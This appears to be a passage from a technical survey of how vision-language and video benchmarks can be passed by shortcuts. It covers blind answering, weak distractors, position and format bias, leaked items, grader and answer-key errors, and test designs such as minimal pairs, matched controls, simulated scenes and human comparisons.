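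The evidence for the other two shortcuts is indirect. Models scored about two points higher on the original diagrams than on cleaned-up redrawings with the same content, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised the originals. But the models may have scored lower on the redrawings because that kind of picture was unfamiliar. Models also scored about five points lower on naming elements than on harder questions, which the researchers attribute to models using recalled knowledge to answer the harder ones. That could be right, but the colours in a crowded chart may also be hard to see.

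Between a full image and none there are many intermediate steps, and Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tried a number of them on open models. Their main test was POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Randomly dropping three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%. They also damaged the photographs directly. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on POPE and on A-OKVQA, which has four-option questions that call for everyday knowledge:

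| Condition | POPE | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 96% | 90% |
| Half the image blacked out | 87% | 79% |
| Three quarters blacked out | 81% | 72% |
| No image | 50% | 51% |

Lan and colleagues describe accuracy without images as near chance, which is true for POPE but not for A-OKVQA. On A-OKVQA, where chance is 25%, the seven models scored between 38% and 51% without the image, so everyday knowledge and the answer options helped considerably.

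The slow decline in the middle rows is harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues see it as a sign that benchmark accuracy overstates how closely models look at details. But photographs contain redundant information, and a person who sees a quarter of a kitchen can still tell whether there is an oven. High accuracy on a damaged image shows that the question could be answered without the whole image, although the model may still have used what was left.

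Their experiments on single objects provide stronger evidence. They took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the exact shape of the object in the photograph. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of "yes" answers fell only from 99% to 94%. Covering a whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its silhouette, lowered the rate to 84%. They then used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that "yes" became wrong. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, so their answers came at least partly from the rest of the scene. A test that contains only ordinary photographs, in which baseball players have gloves, counts such answers as correct.

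Lan and colleagues also offered the models a third option, "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of heavily blurred images, which seems sensible, but never chose it when there was no image.

### Tests that are harder to pass blind

Not every benchmark produces high blind scores. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 points even on the easiest type of question, and no sizable group of questions was answerable from text alone. In *HumanVQA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, while Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller and older model, scored 88.3% and 54.2%. On this test, unlike on MMMU or the video benchmarks, the stronger model had no advantage without the images.

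Repeating a test without the images is an easy way to separate luck from a shortcut, because a shortcut should work every time. GPT-6 Astra tried each of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) three times with the images and videos removed. It passed 67 tasks at least once and 4 all three times.

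## How much do answer options, wording, leaked questions and graders change the score?

Blind tests catch shortcuts that work without the image. When the model has the image and uses it, its score can still be off by several points, and sometimes by tens. Weak distractors and leaked questions raise scores, while awkward wording and wrong answer keys usually lower them. The grader and a model's preference for one position in the list of options can each push the score either way.

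### Options that give the answer away

If two of the distractors in a four-option question are absurd, a model that can't work out the answer can rule them out and guess between the other two options. Suppose a model works out a share p of the answers by the intended route and, on the rest, guesses among the m options that it can't rule out:

score = p + (1 − p) ÷ m

If a model can answer 40% of four-option questions from the images and guesses on the rest, it scores 55% on average when it guesses among all four options and 70% when it can always eliminate two. Its ability to answer from the images is the same in both cases.

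Some distractors are so weak that a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks with two strategies, giving Claude Opus 5 only the answer options and always choosing the most common answer position. The better of the two beat chance by a statistically significant margin on 78 benchmarks. On ExAct, which asks which expert comment fits a video of someone performing a skill, Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 questions (80%) correctly from the options alone, where chance is 20%. In one item about a basketball shot, the four wrong comments used the word "player" and included a reason for the advice, while the right one used "participant" and included no reason.

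Simple rules can exploit such patterns too. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested five rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each of six video benchmarks beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. They picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would probably do worse.

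They then tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same six benchmarks, changing one part of the input at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Chance | No video | Everything supplied | Options shuffled | Digits instead of letters | Video only, no question or options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 20.5 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 19.6 |
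| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 37.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 29.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 12.4 |

Among the conditions that kept the question, removing the video changed scores by far the most, though the model still beat chance on every benchmark. Shuffling or relabelling the options changed no score by more than 1.3 points. In the last column, the model saw the video but not the question or the options, and had to name a letter. It scored about as well as chance, so it gained nothing from favouring certain letters. Piercy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's advantage over chance without the video comes mostly from the question, but they removed the options too, so this condition cannot separate the effects of the two.

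To see what the options contribute, they also had the model answer in its own words. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, compared each reply with the right answer. In another condition, a language model that had not seen the video picked the option closest to the reply.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words, Claude judge | Own words, GPT judge | Own words, matched to an option |
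|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, the score fell by 50 to 58 points when the options were removed, but matching the replies to the options recovered nearly all of the loss. Most of the drop therefore came from replies that matched the right option but that the judges marked wrong. On LVBench and Video-MME v2, a gap of 16 to 19 points remained after matching, so the options probably helped the model find the answer. The true gap may be smaller, because the matcher chose no option for 10% to 13% of the replies on those two benchmarks, and these counted as wrong.

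AI agents that search a long video with tools could also use the options as hints about where to look. Piercy and colleagues let three agents search without the options and revealed them only at the last step. Across 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the scores were within 3.4 points of those with the options available throughout. The options therefore helped mainly when the agent chose its answer. They may have shown the agent what kind of answer was expected or let it eliminate implausible options, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

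In another 2026 experiment, twelve open VLMs had to count the blocks in a three-dimensional object from pictures of two opposite sides. They scored 39 points higher on average when choosing from five options than when writing the number themselves, and one model gained 57.8 points. The researchers had deliberately put the correct number in the middle of the list every time, and without the pictures, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% by always choosing the third option. The 39-point gain is therefore an extreme case that combines the effects of easier answering and a predictable layout.

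### Favourite positions and labels

Some models favour an option because of its place in the list. If this preference simply adds to the model's judgement of each option, testers can remove it:

preference for option i in position j = cᵢ + bⱼ

Here cᵢ is how well option i fits the question, and bⱼ is how much the model favors position j. If the tester rotates the list until every option has been in every position and averages the results, each option gets its cᵢ plus the same average position effect, so the ranking depends only on fit.

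*Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Youzhi Zhang, 2026) tested how option order affects small open VLMs, reading the probability of each option's letter directly instead of letting the model reason in writing. Reversing the options changed 3.5% to 36% of the answers on most datasets and 30% to 45% on MMMU. Averaging over rotations of the list cut the number of changed answers by a factor of 1.1 to 6.6. On a set of satellite images, the smallest model still changed 29% of its answers after averaging, down from 36%, so its preference for certain positions was not simply additive.

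The position of the right answer among the options affects some models much more than others. According to *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), models in the LLaVA family always did best when the right answer came first, and their accuracy with it in the worst position was 33% to 67% of their accuracy with it in the best. For Qwen models, the figure was at least 85%. Most of the models in *DistortBench* (2026), a test of recognising image distortions, chose the four positions about equally often, but Qwen2-VL 7B strongly favoured the last two.

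A model's total score can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. When Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with the options in eight different orders, the gap between its best and worst accuracy on a benchmark was typically only 5 points. Yet the reordering changed its answer to a median of 37% of the questions. Some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out. The 1.3-point limit that Piercy and colleagues found for Gemini 3.6 Flash also applies only to the change in total score, so many individual answers could have changed.

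Position bias, a model's tendency to choose options in a particular position, lowers its score when the right answers are spread evenly, because the model sometimes passes over a right answer elsewhere. It raises the score when the right answers cluster in the favoured position, which can easily happen when a language model writes the test. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models don't spread the right answers evenly when they write multiple-choice questions, including questions about images. Shuffling the options before publishing the test fixes the uneven spread.

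A stricter remedy is to ask each question once for every rotation of the answer options and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses independently among four options would pass about 0.4% of the questions (0.25⁴). Rotation doesn't fix weak distractors, though, because the comment about a "participant" stands out wherever it is in the list.

Labels and punctuation also change scores. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, wrote the same options in 48 formats, varying the labels (A or a, 1 or I), the mark after each label and the separator between options. They rotated the options to control for position. In the worst case, changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-lowest to first among seven models and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. One cause is how some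 models split text into tokens. They may turn "(A" into a single token, so the plain "A" that the model has to answer with never appears as a token in the question. Gemma-3 always keeps the label as a separate token, and its accuracy varied least.

Larger models' scores were not consistently more stable across formats. On V*Bench, a test of finding details in large images, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL varied less between formats than the 7-billion one, but Gemma-3-27B varied by 5.9 points and Gemma-3-4B by 3.9. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on the format, about the same spread as the smaller GPT-5.2-nano. Differences of this size can reorder models with similar scores, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat its 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats.

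### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

Song and colleagues tested how many video benchmarks models could beat with shortcuts. They counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, found public data for 342, and kept the 115 that were in English, used multiple choice and didn't need sound. They sampled about 300 questions from each and had models answer them with progressively more information. They considered a benchmark broken at the first level of information where a model came within five points of the score Gemini 3.5 Flash got when shown the video, usually as 32 frames.

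| What the attacker could use | Benchmarks that broke at this level |
|---|---|
| The answer options | 17 |
| The question as well | 13 |
| Other questions in the test, with their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Did not break at any level | 38 |

35 benchmarks broke before the attacker saw anything from the video, and only a third survived every attack. On the 51 benchmarks where the audit ran both last-level attacks, models typically kept 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Most of these questions evidently don't require a model to follow events in order.

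But benchmarks can be called "broken" for different reasons. If a benchmark is so hard that Gemini 3.5 Flash scores close to chance, a guesser scores within five points of the model even when the options are good. Song and colleagues found that options-level breaks were most common among such benchmarks. A benchmark about facts shown on slides may also be sound even though a single frame is enough to answer its questions. However, the attacks give only a minimum for how exploitable a benchmark is, since a stronger attacker might break some of the 38 that survived.

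Of the benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any visual input, compared with 19% of those from 2024 or earlier. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because language models now write or polish many of the questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text. The difference is uncertain because the older group has only 26 benchmarks, five of which broke that early.

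They then screened the questions from 112 of the benchmarks and kept 840 hard ones as a new test, Video-Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using tools to inspect the video, scored 79.3%, human volunteers scored 55.0%, and the best of nine open models scored 19.0%. The open models scored low partly because the screening discarded questions that two small Qwen models could answer. Claude Opus 5 checked the answer keys against the video frames, so the process may also have favoured questions that Claude gets right.

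### The same question in different words

In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (2025), Khemlani, Tran and colleagues tested whether models can tell left from right. Their dataset, TableTest, consists of computer-generated pictures of objects side by side on a table, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. They asked about the same 4,032 two-object pictures in eight ways, all of which should be easy for any adult. These are the results for two of the three open models they tested.

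| What the model had to do | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether one object is to the left or to the right of the other | 98% | 85% |
| Judge a statement about their positions true or false | 86% | 95% |
| Pick a correct statement out of four | 86% | 84% |
| Pick a statement that is not correct | 44% | 43% |
| Complete "The ___ is on the left side of the table" | 88% | 89% |
| Complete "The blender is to the ___ of the cupcake" | 74% | 84% |
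| Complete "The ___ is to the left of the ___" | 26% | 39% |

Llama 3.2 seems able to tell left from right almost perfectly on the first task but unable to on the last. Its 98% on the first task is hard to explain as luck, so the model must take in the positions of the objects. It can also fill in two blanks, since it got 96% on the last task when two sentences described the scene in place of the picture. It failed when it had to take in the positions from the picture and fill in two blanks at once.

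Even the order of the answer options changed the score. When the question named the object on the left first, the three models together were right 89% of the time if the options were "to the left of, or to the right of" and 66% of the time if the options were reversed. Llama 3.2 handled both orders well, so the drop came from the other two models. One of them, InstructBLIP, recognised 73% of true statements but only 23% of false ones, mostly because it tended to reply "true" whatever the picture showed.

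These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may cope better with left and right, but instructions still matter for newer models. In *ActionLens* (2026), a test of how well models follow who does what and when, Qwen3.5-27B answered the same 1,194 questions under three instructions. It scored 65.9% when told to answer directly, 62.9% when told to think step by step, and 56.2% when told to make a plan first. Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.4% when answering directly, so the choice of instruction changed the score more than a nearly sevenfold difference in model size. The plan-first instruction lowered the larger model's score on questions about interactions from 76.4% to 39.6%, but raised its score on questions about where people were looking from 39.6% to 46.0%.

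Bad wording usually lowers a score, but a tester who tries many wordings and reports the best score will overstate what the model can do with an ordinary question.

### Questions that leak into training data

Test makers publish their questions and answers online so that others can run the test, and AI companies may then collect them as training data. Test items can also enter training data indirectly, through papers that reprint examples or training sets that use the same pictures. The 2015 VQA dataset, A-OKVQA and POPE all use photographs from COCO, a public collection found in many training sets. A model trained on a photograph and its description may remember some of the answers.

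If a model has memorised a share f of the items and answers a share p of the others correctly, its score is f + (1 − f) × p. If p is 50%, memorising one item in ten raises the score from 50% to 55%.

Testers look for contamination in three main ways. They can search the training data for the test's questions and pictures, but the largest developers don't publish theirs. They can check whether a model predicts an item's exact wording suspiciously well, for example by asking it to complete the second half of a question. Or they can write new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops. This last method works with any model, but it needs many new items, and they have to be as hard as the old ones. If the model above scored 55% on 500 old questions and 50% on 500 new ones, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points, so the 5-point drop could be chance. With 2,000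 of each, the margin would be about 3 points.

Piercy and colleagues write that nobody outside the company that made a closed model can verify whether it trained on a particular item. They therefore don't call the above-chance scores without video a sign of memorisation, since good guessing from the wording would produce the same result.

Benchmarks can also repeat questions and share videos. Song and colleagues found that in 63 of the 115 benchmarks, at least half of the questions were near-duplicates of others in the same benchmark. Many of these are legitimate because they come from templates and ask the same thing about different videos. Others are the same item, such as two TimeScope questions about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. They have the same six options and the same answer, though one video lasts an hour and the other three minutes. A tenth of the questions across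 all sources used a video that also appears in another benchmark, so removing one benchmark from the training data may not remove its videos.

Keeping the questions private prevents a model from learning their answers in advance, at least until testers send the questions to a company's servers. But private questions can have the same weak distractors and predictable answers as public ones, and outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. Generating new questions for every test also prevents memorisation, and is easy when a program draws the pictures. A model can still learn patterns in the generator's questions, though, as LLaVA-Video did when it was trained on new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates.

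Practice on a generator does not always teach the wider ability either. In the experiment with blocks, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 new objects and asked it how many blocks of each colour an object had. Its score on different objects from the same generator rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. But the trained model could name the most common colours from the pictures only 35.0% of the time, compared with 74.2% when it was given its own counts as text.

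### Graders and answer keys

Exact matching is predictable but easily rejects correct answers. In the QBench-Video run without video, the benchmark's own scoring program gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3%, less than half of what guessing would earn. Piercy and colleagues ran a more tolerant program on the same answers and got 50.8%. In 562 of 868 cases, the model had put its letter in parentheses, which the original program didn't accept.

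Model judges can handle such variation, but they don't always agree with one another. Piercy and colleagues used two judges, which rated each reply from 0 to 100, and counted a rating of 80 or more as correct. The two judges' ratings of identical replies led to scores up to 11.9 points apart. The Claude judge gave higher scores on NExT-QA and the GPT judge on EgoSchema. Repeated runs of the same judge typically differed by a few hundredths of a point, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. The average advantage of multiple choice over free-form answers ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points, depending on the cut-off for a correct answer.

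Only a comparison with human graders can show which judge is more accurate. Piercy and colleagues cite work on text questions in which model judges given the reference answer nearly matched human grading. In visual question answering, the judge usually compares the response with the reference answer without being given the image, so it may reject a correct description that the reference answer doesn't mention.

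Suppose a judge rejects a share r of the correct answers and accepts a share w of the wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is a then gets:

score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

If a judge rejects 5% of right answers (r) and accepts 15% of wrong ones (w), a model that is right 20% of the time scores 31%, one that is right 60% of the time scores 63%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 87%. A lenient judge raises the scores of weak models most, because they give more wrong answers, so the differences between models look smaller than they are.

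Answer keys can also be wrong. Thirty-four hired annotators answered all 1,549 questions in LVBench, a test of understanding long videos, before seeing the published key. They judged 19 questions unanswerable, and the text of the correct answer changed for 313 of the other 1,530 (20.5%). Most of these changes were rewordings, but for 94 questions, about 6% of the 1,530, a different one of the original options turned out to be right.

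Correcting the answer key raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's score from 84.1% to 84.9% and one agent's score from 82.2% to 86.3%, putting the agent ahead. Errors in the key lower the score of a model that answers from careful analysis of the video, but not that of a model that has memorised the published answers.

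## Which test designs make guessing and shortcuts fail?

Test designers can block many shortcuts in advance instead of looking for them after scoring. The usual methods are minimal pairs, matched controls, simulated scenes and comparisons with people. Each blocks some shortcuts but not others.

### The arithmetic of minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two nearly identical items whose correct answers differ. The balanced photographs in VQA v2 were an early example. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model answers both items correctly. In the example of the diner with two plates or one, a model that answers "yes" to both photographs gets half the items right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random between "yes" and "no" gets both items right in about a quarter of the pairs.

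No model can do better than the coin without seeing the image. If it says "yes" to a question with probability q, it is right about the first photograph with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q, so:

pair accuracy without the image = q × (1 − q)

This is at most 25%, when q = ½. Knowing a lot about dinner guests doesn't help, because both items use the same words.

When two images share the same four options but have different correct answers, random guessing gets both items right 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of the time. If the two options that are wrong for both images are absurd, the model can rule them out and guess between the other two, which raises the chance to 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. A tester who isn't sure the distractors are plausible should therefore compare the pair score with 25%, not 6.25%.

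| What the model does | Two options: items | Two options: pairs | Four options: items | Four options: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to both items | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Rules out the two options that are never right, then guesses | – | – | 50% | 25% |
| Gets each item right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 49% | 70% | 49% |

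In the last row, a pair score of 49% and an ordinary score of 70% describe the same answers, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

With two options, the gap between the scores also shows how often a model repeats itself. If a model gives the same answer to both items in a share s of the pairs, it gets exactly one item right in each of them, so:

pair accuracy = item accuracy − s ÷ 2

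### Minimal Video Pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) describes Minimal Video Pairs, the best-known test of this kind for physical events. The test has about 55,000 multiple-choice questions about videos from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot data and films from psychology experiments on intuitive physics. Each video has a visually similar partner with the same question and the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. When the test came out, people scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%, while random guessing would score 25%.

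The share of pairs that model could really do depends on how it answered the ones it couldn't work out. If it guessed at random on those, it got a quarter of them right by luck, and it could really do (40.2 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 20%, of all the pairs. If it always gave the same answer to both questions in those pairs, it got none of them right by luck, and it could do all 40.2%. The table gives this range for later scores as well. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran all the models in the table on one protocol, except for V-JEPA 2, whose score came from its developers.

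| Who answered | Pair accuracy | Share of pairs they could do |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 | 92.9% | 91–93% |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 58.1% | 44–58% |
| PLM-8B | 49.0% | 32–49% |
| V-JEPA 2 with a language model | 44.5% | 26–45% |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4% | 25–43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% | 22–42% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 29.9% | 7–30% |

All of these are small models, built on language models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show how the largest commercial models would do. The best score has risen by about 18 points since the test came out, but small models are still far behind people. Other published figures may not be directly comparable. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* ranks models on a subset of about 5,000 items. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) drops the language model and trains small classifiers to judge whether a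 clip is physically possible, so its pair scores measure something different.

A model can also score below chance, as VideoLLaMA3-2B did with 23.1%. A model that strongly tends to repeat its answer within a pair scores below chance even if it can work out a few pairs. *The Flip Test* (2026) found an extreme case in video generators, which have to continue a scene from its first frame. The two frames of each pair should lead to opposite outcomes, but the eleven generators predicted the same outcome for 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones. They could therefore have got at most 28% of the real pairs and 11% of the simulated ones right.

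### NaturalBench

The repeated answers matter because they can hide knowledge the model has. *NaturalBench* (2024) shows this with photographs. Each unit has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. A random guesser gets all four image-question combinations right 6.25% of the time. The best of the 55 models in its results, OpenAI's o3, answered 86.1% of individual combinations correctly, 73.4% of questions correctly for both images, and all four combinations correctly in 55.1% of units. People scored 97.5%, 94.6% and 92.1%.

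By the formula above, o3 gave the same answer to both images for about 25% of the questions and got both images wrong for about 1%. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 34% and 1%. So nearly all of these models' mistakes came from giving both images the same answer, rather than from confusing the images with each other.

*NaturalBench* tested how models would do without that habit. Instead of taking a model's two answers separately, the researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards each answer for the two images, and made it give different answers. The share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly for both images rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and the share for LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, rose from 38.6% to 86.2%. The new rule makes the task easier, since it uses the fact that the answers differ and raises chance from 25% to 50%. Even so, the models had evidently picked up far more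 from the images than their ordinary answers showed. A low pair score is good evidence that a model can't be relied on to answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it can't see the difference between the images.

Group scores also make gaps look bigger. On the same answers, the gap between people and o3 is 11 points for single items and 37 points for groups. A model that got 86.1% of items right, with independent mistakes, would get all four items right in 0.861⁴, or 55%, of groups, which is almost exactly o3's group score.

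The design did stop blind answering. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on half of the questions without images, much as the Test-set Stress-Test does, and it still scored at chance on the other half. The same fine-tuning raised its score well above chance on six older benchmarks. However, the researchers picked pairs of photographs whose captions the image-matching models CLIP and BLIP-2 had mixed up. Many VLMs use CLIP to encode images, so the test is probably harder for those models than a random set of similar photographs would be.

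### What pairs leave open

Pairs rule out answers that come from the words alone, but not shortcuts that use the image. A model that counts plates and says "yes" when there are two will get both dinner photographs right without inferring anything about a guest.

The less the two items differ, the fewer such cues there are, but real videos are hard to match closely. Meta's researchers paired the clips in Minimal Video Pairs automatically by visual similarity, and similar clips can still differ in unintended ways. Pairs don't protect against leaked questions, since a model that has memorised both answers passes. Pairing also widens the margin of error, because 1,000 items make only 500 pairs. At a score of 50%, the margin is about 4 points with 500 pairs and 3 points with 1,000 separate items.

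### Matched controls

To catch the plate counter, a tester needs a case in which the suspected cue is there but the usual answer is wrong. For the dinner question, this takes four photographs:

| | Two plates | One plate |
|---|---|---|
| Company is coming (answer "yes") | A second place, laid and untouched | A card on the table reads "Welcome, Anna" |
| No company (answer "no") | The second plate holds the diner's bread | Somebody is eating alone |

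A model that answers by counting plates gets two of the four right. Its overall score is 50%, the same as guessing, but it is always right when the number of plates points to the correct answer and always wrong when it doesn't. A tester should report accuracy separately for these two groups, since the difference measures how much the model depends on the cue. Lan and colleagues used a control of this kind when they replaced objects in photographs.

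Tests about physical events need controls of this kind because the usual outcome is so predictable. Unsupported things fall, so a model that always says a video looks physically normal will be right about nearly all real footage. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) uses 168 pairs of videos to test how far such expectations override what the video shows. Some questions are about whether the video is physically valid, and others are about whether a certain counterintuitive event took place. A model has to get both videos in a pair right, and an answer that the marking program can't read fails the whole pair, so untidy formatting lowers a model's score more than it would on an ordinary test. Conservation-Bench, which tests whether models know that an amount stays the same when its shape or arrangement changes, includes matched cases in which the amount does change.

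Another control removes the evidence and keeps everything else. Kim and colleagues tested models with questions about speed, direction and camera movement in short clips, where chance accuracy was 33.3%. They then replaced each clip with its middle frame, repeated, so that the model got the same number of frames and the same scene but no motion. Two of their models, which had averaged about 95% on the moving clips, fell to 37.9% and 37.6%. This drop is much better evidence that the models used the motion than the high scores alone.

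A control tests only for cues that its designers thought of. If a model relies on the lighting instead of the plates, the four photographs above won't reveal it unless the lighting happens to vary in the right way. Testers usually find possible cues by examining the model's mistakes, or by checking which visible features predict the answer across the whole test.

### Scenes from a simulator

Controls are easier to make when a program draws the scene. The tester can move one object, change nothing else and compute the new answer. New scenes can't have leaked into training data, and the answers don't depend on annotators who get tired or disagree. CLEVR generated its scenes of coloured shapes this way.

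*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) uses a program to generate maze-like patterns of three types, which differ in how their parts connect. The question and its five options are the same for every image, so the text gives no clue to the answer. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with grid size, which makes memorising them impractical.

Two of the five options are never correct. A model that guesses among all five scores about 20%, while one that guesses only among the three possible answers scores about 33.3%, whether it has worked out which they are or is just biased toward them. The unused options let the researchers distinguish these two kinds of failure, which would look much the same on an ordinary three-option test. On the easiest level, with 300 images, seven leading models from mid-2025 scored between 12% and 33.3%. Newer models may do better, but the unused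 options are just as useful for testing them.

The drawback is that these images are unlike anything in most models' training data. A model might fail on a maze of pixels because the picture is unfamiliar, yet make the same judgement correctly on a road map. A model that passes may still fail on a cluttered photograph. Claims about performance beyond simulated scenes therefore need tests that include some real footage.

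A question with an exact answer can still be unfair, because the simulator knows where every object will go and the viewer sees only the picture. In Physion, a set of simulated videos about whether objects will touch, the result of some trials with a rolling object and a ledge depends on details of how the scene is drawn. On the videos that most people got wrong, people were right only 30.7% of the time. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so these videos were misleading, not just difficult.

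Kim and colleagues' compromise is to edit real footage in ways that determine the correct answer. If they reverse a clip of somebody opening a rice cooker, the answer changes from "opening" to "closing". Mirroring a clip swaps left and right, and showing a longer stretch of it in the same number of frames makes the motion faster. They made 14 kinds of edit, mainly to produce training data, but testers could use them too. The labels are fairly accurate. In a check of 300 clips in which the motion was supposed to speed up or slow down halfway, the measured motion matched the label in 97.7% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some errors are unavoidable because the method assumes that the original movement was steady. Reversed footage can also look odd, for example when crumbs fly upwards, and a model might learn to spot that instead of following the action.

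Their results also show how well training on a generator's clips carries over to other tests. On six sets of new clips from their own generator, with speeds, footage or combinations missing from the training data, their models averaged 94.5% to 96.3%, while open models without this training averaged 43.5% to 55.5%. On Minimal Video Pairs, which other people built, the same training method produced the 58.1% in the table above. That beats every rival in the comparison, but a tester who used only the generator's own items would have thought the problem nearly solved.

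### Comparing models with people

Human scores show whether a question is answerable. If people get 92.9% of the minimal video pairs right, the videos must contain the information needed. But a human score depends on who the people were and what they were allowed to do. Three careful annotators produced the figures for *NaturalBench*, while the figures for Physion come from about 100 paid online workers per video. Neither group represents people in general. A fair comparison also requires giving people and models the same evidence, such as the same part of the video at a similar frame rate, and reporting whether people could replay it, how long they had and whether they had practised.

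Equal scores can still hide different behaviour, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*. They used 1,200 Physion videos covering eight kinds of event, such as collisions, falling towers and dominoes. Each video stops early, and the task is to predict whether two marked objects will touch. Each model had a video or image encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, and a small readout that they trained on 8,005 labelled clips to predict "contact" or "no contact". The models had no language component. The researchers trained eight readouts for each encoder, from different random starting points, and gave the models about 1.5 seconds of video to match what people had seen.

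The best encoder, V-JEPA 2, scored 73.2%, and people scored 74.2%. Yet the majority answer of the eight readouts differed from people's majority answer on 26.4% of the videos, compared with 4.8% between people.

Li and colleagues got the 4.8% by splitting each video's raters into two halves at random and comparing the halves' majority votes. If 70% of people say "contact" for some video, two people picked at random will disagree 42% of the time, but two crowds of 50 will nearly always have the same majority. So the comparison shows that the models differ from the crowd's stable opinion, but not that a model departs from it five times as often as an individual person does. Two single readouts of the same encoder disagreed on about 16% of the videos.

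Two answerers who are right on 73.2% and 74.2% of two-way questions could disagree on as few as 1% of them, if they made nearly all the same mistakes, or as many as 52.6%, if they never made the same one. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 39%. The observed disagreement was only 26.4%, so the models shared some of people's mistakes, though far fewer than two crowds share with each other.

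Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement by luck)

Kappa measures agreement beyond luck, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck. If both sides say "contact" about half the time, they agree by luck on about 50% of the videos. The models and people agreed on 73.6%, so kappa is roughly (0.736 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.47, close to the published 0.48. For the two halves of the crowd, it is (0.952 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.90, against a published 0.91. Correcting for luck matters most when one answer is common. Two answerers who each say "yes" 90% of the time, without looking, will agree on about 82% of items but have a kappa of about 0.

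The overall scores were close because larger differences cancelled out. V-JEPA 2 was 11.8 points better than people when the objects were linked together, but 11.8 points worse when something rolled or slid and 10.5 points worse on dominoes. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on patterns in the visible scene, while people imagine what will happen next. Consistent with this, models and people disagreed on only 10.5% of the videos in which the objects were already touching at the end, so that nobody had to predict anything, compared with 26.8% of the others. But the first group contains only about 38 videos. Features of the unseen outcome also predicted the disagreements better than visible features did, but the researchers acknowledge that outcome features are tied to the right answer by construction, so this finding is only suggestive.

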